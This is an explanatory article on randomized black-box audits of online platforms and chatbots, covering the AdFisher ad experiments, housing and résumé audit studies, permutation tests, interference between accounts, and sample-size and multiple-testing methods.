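# Randomized black-box audits of deployed AI platforms

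## What is a randomized black-box audit?

A randomized black-box audit is an experiment that an outsider runs on a live system, such as an advertising network, a hiring tool or a chatbot, without seeing its inner workings. The auditor varies one feature of the input, randomly assigns which accounts or inputs get each version, and compares the outputs. Social scientists developed the approach decades ago to detect racial discrimination by landlords and employers, and researchers have applied it to software since about 2010.

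Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, ran such an experiment on Google's advertising. Their software started 1,000 browsers, ten at a time, with no history or cookies. It randomly set half of them to "female" and half to "male" on Google's Ad Settings page, where users could view and edit the profile Google had inferred about them. Within each batch, stated gender was the only difference Google could see between the two groups. All the browsers visited the same 100 employment websites and then the Times of India's site, where the software recorded the ads Google served. Google showed one career coaching service's ads for "$200k+" executive positions 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

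The researchers had black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and observe outputs but did not see the code, the model weights or any of Google's data. Each browser served as a synthetic account, or sock puppet, which the auditor creates and runs to stand in for a user. Stated gender was the signal, the feature that the system can see and the auditor varies. Because a signal is distinct from the trait itself, the result concerns what happens when a user's settings page reads "female", and no women took part in the experiment.

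The experiment randomly assigned browsers to groups, which makes the browser the unit of assignment. The number of browsers sets the effective sample size because ads shown to the same browser are not independent of one another. The experiment therefore had 1,000 units, even though those browsers received more than 2,000 coaching ads.

Random assignment lets the auditor draw causal conclusions. The browsers still differed in small ways, such as the order in which the computer ran them, but these differences were distributed randomly across both groups. If the ads differed by more than chance would produce, the gender setting was the only systematic explanation. Datta and colleagues tested for such a difference with a permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences obtained by reshuffling the group labels.

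The researchers could not tell what had caused the gap. It could have been Google, the coaching service, or some interaction between advertisers' bids. When they looked at the same set-up in July 2014, the coaching ads had dropped from 2,170 showings to 48. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few for statistical significance.

### From housing testers to résumés

The method descends from the paired test for housing discrimination. In the 1940s, activists began visiting housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally, according to *AI Auditing*, a 2026 university lecture by Head and Metaxa. Oh and Yinger (2015) date the first paired tests to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups ran them together. A paired test matches two testers, one white and one from a minority, on whatever matters to the transaction and sends each to make an inquiry (Ross, *Paired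 Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, 2002). HUD, the US housing department, counts four national studies of this kind, released in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The last included more than 8,000 tests in 28 markets, according to Inman's *Agents are more likely to deny housing options to minorities* (2013). It found that blatant refusals had become rarer, but that minority testers were still told about and shown fewer homes than white testers.

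Researchers audit landlords instead of asking them about prejudice because people tend to give the socially acceptable answer when asked. *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* (Gaddis, 2017) gives this as the reason for using audits.

In paired testing, researchers can choose homes at random but cannot randomly assign race to testers, and two people always differ in more than race. Testers also know what the study is for, which may affect how they behave. Because testers are expensive, studies use few pairs, so one badly matched pair can largely determine the result.

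A correspondence study replaces human testers with matched fictitious applications that differ in one trait, and the auditor compares the replies. The classic example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from job websites, removed the names and moved the résumés between cities. A Boston job seeker's résumé, for example, became a template for Chicago after they replaced its schools and employers with Chicago ones. They chose names from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, keeping those far more common in one racial group than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people did not readily associate with the group indicated by the birth records.

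Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper ads for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs, usually with two stronger and two weaker résumés per ad. In each pair, they randomly chose which résumé got an African-American-sounding name and which got a white-sounding one. They sent 4,870 résumés, half under each kind of name. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 per cent of the time, compared with 6.45 per cent for those with African-American-sounding names. They estimated that a white-sounding name had the same effect on callbacks as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent for African-American-sounding names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

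The same résumé sometimes went out under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, so the gap can only come from the names. It is less certain what employers inferred from them. Some may have missed the racial cue, and others may have inferred social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the class explanation against data on mothers' education and found little support for it. They measured only callbacks, not job offers or wages.

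Their result applies to a labour market as a whole and is little evidence about any one employer in it. For 83 per cent of the ads, no applicant got a callback under any name. Online platforms differ in this respect, as Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) point out in *Auditing Algorithms*. In some countries Google's share of searches reaches 98 per cent, so an audit of search engines is in practice an audit of Google. The auditor can send thousands of queries to the same target and draw a conclusion about that company, which gives the company a strong reason to resist the audit.

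### Sweeney's searches

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) combined the first names from the résumé study with a second published list and added two more. She then collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. She needed real people's names because advertisers bid on exact combinations of first name and surname. In autumn 2012, she searched each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site where Google supplied the ads.

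The most frequent advertiser was Instant Checkmate, a seller of public records. On reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 60 per cent of its ads beside black-identifying names and 48 per cent of those beside white-identifying names. On google.com, 92 per cent of its ads for black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 80 per cent for white-identifying names, although the 80 per cent figure is based on only 66 ads. These ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

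This black-box audit was not randomized. Each first name came with a real person's surname and online presence, rather than being randomly assigned to otherwise identical queries. Sweeney's data therefore firmly establish the disparity but not its cause. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, surnames might account for part of the gap, or Google's system might have learned from users' clicks which wording to favour.

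She also had to know what to look for, and she did because she had already noticed the arrest ads beside names like her own. Datta and colleagues automated that step by training a classifier on 900 of their browsers to guess a browser's group from its ads. They tested it on the other 100, then found the coaching service by looking at which ads the classifier had used to tell the groups apart.

### Five kinds of algorithm audit

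Sandvig and colleagues sorted the possible designs into five types, using "audit" loosely enough to include some that are not experiments.

| Type | What the auditor does | Random assignment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code audit | Obtains the algorithm and examines it | No |
| Non-invasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their ordinary results | No |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated automated queries and records the answers | Not in the form they describe |
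| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | Yes |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to act as testers | Yes |

Code audits have a precedent. American Airlines owned SABRE, the booking system that many travel agents used, and adjusted its display to favour American's own flights. In 1984 US regulators ordered that the sorting criteria be open to anyone who asked. But Sandvig and colleagues doubt that reading a modern algorithm would settle much, because engineers don't write explicit instructions to discriminate and the algorithm's behaviour depends on the data as much as on the code. Reddit, the discussion site, published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of it did. Some of them ran data through the code to see what happened, which is close to what a black-box auditor does.

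Scraping is usually not a randomized audit, because the script collects whatever the platform returns, as Sweeney's searches largely did. It becomes an experiment if the script draws a name or a location at random and inserts it into an otherwise identical query, which makes the query the unit of assignment. Tests of chatbots often take this form, with the prompt as the unit.

Crowdsourced audits permit random assignment but do not guarantee it. Sandvig and colleagues had in mind hired testers who follow instructions, and they favoured this design because using human testers carries less legal risk than using fake accounts run by software. Many later projects under the same label only collect what volunteers happen to see, as Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sociotechnical Audits*, so they are observational studies.

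### What other methods can show

An auditor who observes real users can learn what people actually receive and how often, which synthetic accounts cannot show. Datta and colleagues do not claim that their browsers' experience was typical of anyone's. Observation is weaker at explaining differences. If women see fewer ads for executive jobs, the cause may be their stated gender, their browsing, the hours they keep or the sites they visit, and in ordinary life all of these vary together.

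A platform can randomly assign real users to different versions of its algorithm and track what they do next. Outsiders can't change the algorithm, so they depend on the company to run the right test and publish the result. Lam and colleagues partly got around this by paying 244 people to install a browser extension. They recorded the participants' ads for a week, then paired participants at random and swapped each person's ads with their partner's for a second week. People's own targeted ads did better on every measure, including clicks, recognition and stated interest. But the partner's ads scored higher after a week of exposure than before it, so familiarity may explain some of targeting's apparent effect. An audit with synthetic accounts could not have found this, because it would have had no real users whose opinions could change.

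Access to a platform's code, logs or training data can show why a difference arises and who is responsible for it. An investigator with the coaching service's targeting choices and Google's auction records might quickly settle what the experiment on Ad Settings left open. Inside data can also reveal harms that matched inputs miss. Ross's chapter for the National Academies explains that if a housing firm applies one policy to everybody, and the policy happens to disadvantage a minority, paired testers will get equal treatment and the test will find nothing. Head and Metaxa describe an American health care algorithm that scored patients' risk by using their costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Changing only the race on a record would probably not have exposed this, since the bias came in through the costs.

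A randomized black-box audit provides causal evidence about the product as the public encounters it, without needing the company's cooperation or relying on its claims. A well-run experiment can show that a signal has an effect, but it cannot prove that no effect exists.

### Discrimination, steering and broken rules

Auditors have mostly asked whether a system discriminates. Datta and colleagues define discrimination neutrally, as a change in treatment caused by belonging to a class. This definition can include differences that few people object to, such as showing men and women different clothing ads. Whether a given difference is unjust is a moral or legal question to be argued after the experiment.

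A system can serve everyone and still steer them in different directions. PRRAC, an American civil rights research group, describes a test in 1970s Milwaukee in which none of the testers had stated a preference for any neighbourhood. The agent brought white testers a book of homes on the south side, and brought the African-American tester a book of homes on the west side, which included many racially integrated neighbourhoods. Counting the homes offered could have missed this difference. Software can also steer all its users the same way. Two matched travel agents using SABRE would have seen the same slanted list, so an auditor would have had to compare how the system ranked different airlines' flights, rather than what each agent saw. This sort of manipulation has drawn more attention as the field has widened. Head and Metaxa credit a survey by Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), *Auditing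 Algorithms: Understanding Algorithmic Systems from the Outside In*, with extending audits from discrimination to any social or legal standard. They also mention the popular rumour that Uber charges more when a customer's phone battery is low.

An auditor can also test whether a platform breaks its own stated rules or the law, which is a separate question from whether it discriminates. Google's policies allowed it to serve different ads by gender, so the gap in the coaching ads did not violate them. In another experiment, Datta and colleagues had browsers visit websites about substance abuse. Google then showed ads for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times to those browsers and never to the control group. Google's rules barred advertisers from using health information to target people who had visited their sites. The researchers considered these ads a violation, though Google had never specified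 what counted as health information.

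## How does random assignment show that a platform's system caused a difference?

Ideally, an auditor would run one browser twice, once with its gender set to "male" and once with it set to "female", and compare the ads. But Google's advertising system changes constantly and outsiders can't reset it, so the second run would begin from a different state. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that no black-box method can show with certainty that such a system used an input, because a system that ignored its inputs could have produced the same outputs by coincidence. The auditor can only show that a coincidence is very unlikely, and random assignment lets them calculate how unlikely.

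Tschantz and colleagues explain the reasoning with an example about mice. A scientist gives a drug to half of a large group of mice, and every treated mouse dies while every untreated one lives. If the scientist chose the treated mice at random, it is extremely unlikely that they were exactly the mice that were going to die anyway. The scientist must also avoid introducing any other difference between the groups afterwards. If the treated mice were also handled more, the handling might have killed them. In an audit, browsers or accounts take the place of the mice.

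### A worked example with eight accounts

Suppose an auditor suspects that a platform shows ads for executive coaching more often to accounts with a stated gender of "male". The null hypothesis is that the setting makes no difference to any account's ads. The auditor creates eight identical accounts and randomly sets four to "male" and four to "female". All eight visit the same pages at the same time, and the auditor counts the coaching ads that each one receives. These are invented results:

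| Account | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | male | female | female | male | male | female | male | female |
| Coaching ads | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The auditor now needs a test statistic, a single number that will be large if the suspicion is right. An obvious choice is the male group's total minus the female group's total, which is 26 − 11 = 15. The auditor should choose the statistic before seeing the results, since almost any data will look striking by some measure.

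The last step is the permutation test. If the null hypothesis is true, account 3 would have received its five ads under either setting, and the same goes for the other seven accounts. The eight counts are therefore fixed, and chance decided only which four accounts got the "male" setting. There are 70 ways to choose four accounts from eight, and the random draw made all of them equally likely. The auditor calculates the difference for each of the 70 and finds the share that are at least as large as the real one:

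p = (groupings with a difference of 15 or more) ÷ (all 70 groupings)

Only two groupings qualify. One is the real grouping, and the other swaps accounts 3 and 5, which gives a difference of 17. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the four highest counts had all been in the male group, only the real grouping would have qualified, and the p-value would have been 1/70, or about 0.014. That is the smallest one-sided p-value possible with eight accounts split four and four, however many ads they receive.

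The test is one-sided because it counts only differences in the direction the auditor predicted. An auditor with no prediction would also have to count the two groupings that favour the female group by 15 or more. The p-value would then be 4/70, or about 0.057, which is above the threshold.

A p-value of 0.029 means that if the platform ignored gender, a random draw would produce a gap at least this large 2.9 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the platform ignores gender. An auditor who reports an effect only when the p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore wrongly report one in at most 5 per cent of audits where no effect exists. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) states this guarantee formally for any threshold.

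Datta's talk slides, *Checking Privacy Expectations on Personalized Ads and Ad Settings*, contain a similar example with ten browsers. Five browsers visited car websites and then received 19, 22, 30, 30 and 31 car-related ads, while five idle browsers received 0, 0, 2, 5 and 6. There are 252 ways to split ten browsers into two groups of five, and no other split gives a gap as large as the real one. The p-value is therefore 1/252, or about 0.004.

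### Accounts are not independent

Many common significance tests assume that units don't affect one another, but accounts on the same platform often do. Statisticians call this interference. Tschantz and colleagues checked for it by having a browser collect Google's ads, sometimes alone and sometimes alongside seven others. They repeated the comparison four times, and each time the browsers running alone received a wider variety of ads. In one repeat, the browsers received 46 different ads when running alone and 33 when running alongside others.

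In advertising, the accounts can interfere with one another because they draw on the same advertisers, whose budgets are limited. Every ad slot is sold at auction, and an ad shown to one account uses up money that could have bought an ad for another. The auctions also change from hour to hour as advertisers start, stop and adjust their campaigns.

The ads a single account receives aren't independent of one another either. Tschantz and colleagues had two browsers reload a page of the *Chicago Tribune*'s website 200 times, once a minute. Each browser received certain kinds of ads for a while and then switched to different ones, possibly because Google was moving it between pools of ads. Platforms also run their own tests on users, and an account included in one may receive unusual ads until the test ends.

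Treating such ads as independent can produce many false findings. Tschantz and colleagues ran 20 experiments in which they treated both groups of browsers identically, so there was no effect to find. At the 5 per cent threshold, a sound test should give about one false alarm in 20. Permutation tests with three different statistics each gave one false alarm. The standard chi-squared test, which here treated every ad as a separate observation, gave 12.

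A permutation test still works when accounts affect one another, and Athey, Eckles and Imbens (2015) explain why in *Exact P-values for Network Interference*. The hypothesis that a treatment has no effect at all is "sharp", meaning it specifies what would have happened to every unit under every possible assignment. Accounts 1 and 2 in the example may well have competed for the same ad. But if the gender settings have no effect on anything, the two accounts would have competed in the same way however those settings were assigned, so the eight counts stay fixed and the calculation holds.

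The drawback is that a small p-value is evidence only that some account's setting affected some account's ads, and the two accounts may be different. For example, setting account 1 to "male" could have drawn ads away from account 2. Testing whether accounts affect one another requires a different procedure. The hypothesis that they don't still allows each account's own setting to matter, so it doesn't determine what every account's count would have been under other assignments. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) reviews the methods. In the basic version, the analyst picks a few "focal" accounts, holds their settings fixed, and checks whether their results vary with the settings of the others.

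Interference can also distort the size of a difference. Liu, Mao and Kang (2020), in *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design*, give the example of an advertiser with $100 who pays $20 per ad. If a platform improves its ad matching for half of its users, and the advertiser's whole budget goes to that half, the experiment will show a large gain, even though the advertiser still buys five ads, as before. In two real marketplaces, they found that experiments that ignored this problem typically overestimated effects by one to two times. Basse, Azari Soufiani and Lambert (2016), in *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments*, had warned of severe bias in ad auctions.

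Both teams recommend splitting each advertiser's budget into separate budgets for the two groups, and *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes the same remedy. Only the platform can do this, so an outside auditor should treat the size of the gap as approximate but can still rely on the p-value. Shared budgets probably had little effect on the gap in Google's coaching ads, because at the price Datta and colleagues assumed, about $0.00069 per showing, all 2,170 coaching ads would have cost the advertiser around $1.50.

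### Blocking

Datta and colleagues ran the coaching experiment with AdFisher, a program they wrote to automate the whole procedure. They named it after Ronald Fisher, the statistician who developed this approach to significance testing. AdFisher opened fresh Firefox browsers on a single machine, so all groups had the same location and operating system. No browser began collecting ads until every browser running alongside it had finished visiting the employment sites.

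The machine could run only ten browsers at once. Ten is too few to detect a subtle effect, but ads change over time, so comparing browsers from different days would add a lot of noise. Datta and colleagues therefore used blocking, which means randomizing within batches of near-identical units run at the same time and comparing only within batches. AdFisher ran 100 blocks of ten browsers over 45 hours, with five browsers in each block set to male and five to female. If an advertiser had launched a campaign halfway through, the later blocks would all have received more of its ads, but the male and female browsers would have been equally exposed to the change.

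The permutation test must also reshuffle labels only within each block. In the eight-account example, the auditor might have run two blocks of four accounts, with two of each gender in each block. Each block allows six ways to assign the labels, which makes 36 in total instead of 70. The smallest possible p-value therefore rises to 1/36, or about 0.028. Blocking makes a very small experiment somewhat less precise, but the loss is negligible in a larger one, since even ten blocks of ten browsers allow about 10²⁴ reshufflings. That is too many to calculate, so AdFisher drew a million of them at random and estimated the p-value from those.

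An auditor can also group accounts by behaviour, as Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) did on the social network X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They wrote 14 personas, each with its own demographic details and politics, and had a language model decide which posts each persona's accounts would like, follow up or ignore. Of each persona's 80 accounts, 20 kept the persona's own profile, 20 changed only the age, 20 only the gender and 20 only the location. The accounts being compared followed the same instructions, so a difference in what X showed them could not come from a difference in the personas' tastes.

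### Choosing what to measure

A test can detect only the kind of difference its statistic measures. In another set of 20 experiments, Tschantz and colleagues had half the browsers visit car websites before collecting ads. When they counted each browser's car-related ads, they found a significant difference in 18 of the 20 experiments. When they recorded only whether a browser had received any such ad, they found no significant differences, because most browsers in both groups had received at least one.

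Averages can also hide effects. Morosini and colleagues first estimated the average effect of each signal on six kinds of content across all personas. Two of the 18 estimates were significant at the 5 per cent level, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. But when they allowed the effects to differ between personas, they rejected the hypothesis of no effect for each of the six kinds of content. The same signal change seems to have increased a kind of content for some personas and reduced it for others, leaving an average near zero. They describe the results for individual personas as exploratory. Their analysis allows for dependence among one account's daily results but assumes that different accounts' results are independent, which a permutation test does not need to assume.

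Datta and colleagues used their classifier, a program that learned from examples, to predict a browser's gender setting from its ads, so they didn't have to guess in advance which ads would differ. If the setting has no effect, the ads contain no information about it and the classifier should be right about half the time. Accuracy well above 50 per cent means that the two groups received systematically different ads. Accuracy is a suitable test statistic because it condenses hundreds of possible differences into one number.

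The classifier used logistic regression, which gives each ad a positive or negative weight. For each browser, it multiplies each ad's weight by the number of times the browser received that ad, adds up the results, and predicts one gender if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. After setting the weights on the 900 training browsers, AdFisher correctly predicted the gender setting of 93 per cent of the 100 test browsers.

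The separate test browsers are essential because each group received more than 500 different ads, and some will turn up more often in one group by luck. The fourth-strongest sign of a "male" browser in the classifier's weights was probably one such accident. It was an ad for trucking jobs, which AdFisher recorded eight times in the male group and never in the female group, but all eight showings went to the same browser. A classifier can use many accidents like this to achieve high accuracy on the browsers it learned from, even if the platform ignores gender. The accidents won't recur in new browsers, so high accuracy on the test set is evidence of a real difference.

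AdFisher then ran the permutation test on the 100 test browsers. It kept the classifier's predictions fixed, reshuffled the true labels within each block a million times, and counted the correct predictions each time. Datta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0000053. They always report the upper end of a confidence interval, and this is the value that results when no reshuffling produces as many correct predictions as the real labels. The p-value was still below 0.00005 after a correction for the five experiments they ran on gender.

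Most of the difference between the two groups came from the coaching service's ads. Its more common ad reached 402 of the 500 "male" browsers and 60 of the 500 "female" ones, so labelling every browser that received it as male and the rest as female would have been right 84 per cent of the time. Counting browsers is also more reliable than comparing the raw totals of 1,852 and 318 showings, because a few browsers that received the same ad repeatedly could have produced a large gap in those totals.

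### The reruns of July 2014

The coaching result was the only significant one among the five experiments on gender. Each used 100 blocks of ten browsers.

| Month in 2014 | Sites visited first | Ads collected from | Accuracy | p-value before correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May | Employment | Times of India | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| May | None | Times of India | 48% | 0.77 |
| July | Employment | Times of India | 55% | 0.20 |
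| July | Employment | The Guardian | 57% | 0.12 |
| July | Employment and the ten most popular US sites | Times of India | 56% | 0.14 |

The third row shows a repeat of the original experiment, run when the coaching ads had almost disappeared. One of those ads was still the new classifier's second most useful sign of a "male" browser, but the ads appeared too rarely to raise its accuracy much above chance. Datta and colleagues think a longer experiment might have found a significant difference.

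The July results don't undermine the finding from May, because May's p-value is so small that chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. But they do show how narrow the finding was. It depended on two ads from one company, and it could disappear as soon as the company changed its campaign. Other platforms change too. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes a rerun of earlier experiments with synthetic accounts on TikTok. The rerun took about nine person-months and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years.

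The coaching experiment has also become harder to repeat. Google stopped letting people view or edit their demographic details on Ad Settings unless they signed in, according to the project's web page, *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*.

### The substance-abuse experiment

AdFisher's experiment on substance abuse held up better. Half of the browsers visited the 100 most popular websites on the subject while the other half sat idle. All then collected ads from the Times of India, and the classifier correctly identified 81 per cent of the test browsers. Datta and colleagues ran three variations in July, including one that used ads from the Guardian, and found a significant difference every time, with accuracies from 62 to 98 per cent.

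The experiment tested whether Ad Settings accurately showed users what Google knew about them. The page listed no interests for any of the 500 browsers that had visited the websites, although their ads had clearly changed, so a user who checked it would have seen no sign that the visits affected their ads.

The cause is harder to describe here than in the gender experiment, where the groups differed in one setting, because visiting 100 websites changes many things at once. The sites also cover other topics, and some belong to advertisers, including the Watershed, the rehabilitation centre whose ads kept appearing in the browsers afterwards. Datta and colleagues suspect remarketing, in which a company pays to show ads to people who have already visited its site. If so, the ads could have appeared without Google inferring anything about drug use. The experiment shows that visiting those 100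 sites changed the ads, but it can't show that an interest in substance abuse was the cause.

### Cause, blame and injustice

A statistically insignificant result can have several explanations. AdFisher found no significant change in ads after browsers visited adult sites or sites about infertility or mental disorders. Google might not use such visits, or the effect might have been too small to detect. Google might also have recognised the experiment, since all the browsers shared one IP address. Tschantz and colleagues point out that showing there is no effect at all would require checking every possible statistic under every possible sequence of inputs.

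The gender experiment also doesn't show how often real people encounter the same gap. To measure that, Datta and colleagues would have needed a random sample of users, with their own browsers, locations and habits. Auditors also tend to look where they expect to find something. Tschantz and colleagues first tried collecting ads from Fox News, found no effects, and switched to the Times of India. This is a legitimate way to show that an effect exists somewhere, but the results can't be used to estimate how widespread it is.

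Random assignment can show that a setting caused a difference, but not who is responsible for it. AdFisher studied Google and its advertisers as a single system because it had no access to the messages that passed between them. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018) lists several ways the gap could have arisen. Google's staff could have programmed it. The Barrett Group, which ran the coaching ads, could have targeted men. Other advertisers could have bid more to reach women and priced the coaching ads out, or Google's software could have learned from real users that men clicked on these ads more often. In each case, the gender setting caused the difference, but different people would be responsible for it.

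Journalists asked both companies about the difference. Google suggested that advertisers generally target women more, which fits the explanation about competing bids. The Barrett Group denied targeting by gender and said it looked for people over 45 with executive experience who earned more than $100,000 a year. More men than women fit that description, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because the 1,000 browsers had all behaved identically and Google had no reason to infer that the "male" ones were older or richer. If the Barrett Group's criteria produced the gap, Google's system must have linked them to gender using data about other people. Finding out which explanation is right requires an experiment in which the auditor buys the ads.

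Datta and colleagues accept that no experiment can show whether the difference was unjust, but they argue separately that it was. They argue that encouraging more men than women to seek highly paid jobs could widen the gender pay gap, even if an algorithm did it only to get more clicks. They also think it possible that nobody was at fault, and one can agree that the outcome was unjust without knowing who, if anyone, did something wrong.

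## How large must an audit be, and when is a null result informative?

The value of a null result, such as AdFisher's on gender in July 2014, depends on the audit's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power.

According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), experimental scientists routinely plan their sample sizes, but people who test language models rarely do. They tend to use however many items the dataset contains.

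### The sample-size formula

Suppose an auditor wants to compare how often something happens in two groups of equal size. The number of independent units needed in each group is roughly:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 per cent power. To tell 50 per cent from 55 per cent, the auditor needs 2.80² × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.05², or about 1,560 units per group.

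Halving the difference an audit must detect roughly quadruples the number of units it needs. Detecting a difference between 50 and 52.5 per cent takes about 6,270 units per group, while detecting one between 50 and 60 per cent takes only about 385. Outcomes with rates near zero vary less, so detecting the same difference takes fewer units. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measured how often AI agents leak private information, calculates that 117 cases could detect a difference of 11.7 percentage points and 50 cases a difference of 17.2. For rates around 50 per cent, 117 cases per group would detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

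Subgroups are often too small for an audit to detect a gap in error rates. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, estimates that 8,000 patients per group give 73 per cent power to detect a five-point gap. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark was that large, and the median subgroup had 308 patients.

The formula also requires an effect size, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. The auditor can plan for the smallest difference that would matter, or collect data in stages and stop when the evidence is strong enough. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes the second approach for privacy audits, where samples are often 100 to 1,000 times larger than the theoretical minimum. Collecting data in stages requires a test designed for repeated looks at the data. An auditor who reruns an ordinary test after every batch, and stops at the first significant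 result, will get false alarms far more than 5 per cent of the time.

### More accounts or more posts?

The formula counts independent units, and posts shown to the same account aren't independent. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of posts per account and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between accounts. With 200 posts per account and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 11. Dividing the number of posts by it gives the number of independent posts that would carry the same information:

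| Accounts | Posts per account | Total posts | Equivalent independent posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 365 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 396 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 2,050 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 3,650 |

Collecting ten times as many posts from the same 20 accounts adds almost nothing. Those accounts can't provide more information than 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 independent posts, however long they run. Spreading the original 4,000 posts over 200 accounts multiplies the information by more than five, so adding accounts usually helps more than adding posts. An auditor who collects 200 posts per account needs about 86 accounts in each group to tell 50 per cent from 55 per cent.

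A pilot can supply an estimate of ρ, but each outcome needs its own estimate. In an advertising experiment on Meta, Pal and Susarla (2026, *Algorithm or Creative?*) found that treating every showing of an ad as independent understated the variance of women's share of the audience about fivefold. For click rates in the same campaign, that assumption gave about the right variance.

Some audits still treat posts or ads as the units of analysis. *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes a TikTok audit with eight accounts, one minor and one adult for each of four interests. The audit tested differences between proportions of ads as if every ad were independent. With only one account for each combination of age and interest, the test can't separate the effect of age or interest from anything else peculiar to that account.

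### Pairs and repeated questions

An auditor can send a chatbot the same prompt twice, changing only the name. Pairing removes the variation between prompts, since a strong job application is strong under both names. McNemar's test excludes the pairs that get the same answer under both names and compares how many of the remaining pairs differ in each direction.

Suppose a model approves 50 per cent of applications under one name and 55 per cent of the same applications under another. If the answer changes in 15 per cent of pairs, 10 per cent one way and 5 per cent the other, an auditor needs about 470 pairs for 80 per cent power to detect the difference. That is 940 outputs, compared with about 3,120 without pairing. Pairing reduces the number this much only when the two answers in a pair are closely related. If they were unrelated, the auditor would need about 1,560 pairs, which is as many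 outputs as without pairing.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used 766 to 2,500 pairs in the final stage of its tests on language models and reported 52 biases of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval included zero for 17 of them. This may be partly because the paper used an interval method designed for independent groups, which loses the precision gained from pairing.

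Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Repeating a prompt averages out that randomness but doesn't make the set of prompts more representative. The design effect applies here too, with the prompt in place of the account. If ρ, now the correlation between answers to the same prompt, is 0.3, ten answers to each of 100 prompts carry as much information as single answers to about 270 different prompts. It also helps to send some prompts twice unchanged to measure how often the answers differ by chance.

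Opoku and Banahene (2026) ran into the same limit in *CleanScore*. They tested whether language models did better on published exam questions than on reworded versions, which could mean that the models had seen the published wording in training. In a related experiment, they trained four models on leaked questions, then repeated the training three times with different random seeds. The repeats didn't narrow the interval around their main estimate, because every run used the same questions.

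### Correcting for many tests

Adding signals to an experiment leaves fewer units for each comparison and creates more chances of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result when no effect exists.

The simplest correction for multiple tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but also keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5 per cent. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and, with five tests, compares the first with 0.05 ÷ 5, the second with 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among all those reported, provided the tests are independent or positively related. With five tests, it compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 ×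 k ÷ 5, then counts the largest p-value that passes and all smaller ones as findings.

Here are five invented p-values:

| p-value | Holm threshold | Passes Holm? | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Passes Benjamini-Hochberg? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | No |
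| 0.300 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, four results would count as significant. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps three, Holm two and Bonferroni one. Holm suits an audit meant to support a specific accusation against a company, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search for leads.

In Opoku and Banahene's audit, an alternative detection method flagged one of ten combinations of model and exam, with a p-value of 0.017. That result is not significant under the Holm correction, which requires the smallest of ten p-values to be at most 0.005, and none of the ten is significant under Benjamini-Hochberg.

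### Effects that cancel

Suppose stating an older age raises the share of political posts by 6 percentage points for left-leaning accounts and lowers it by 6 points for right-leaning ones. If each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, a joint test can detect the two effects even though their average is zero.

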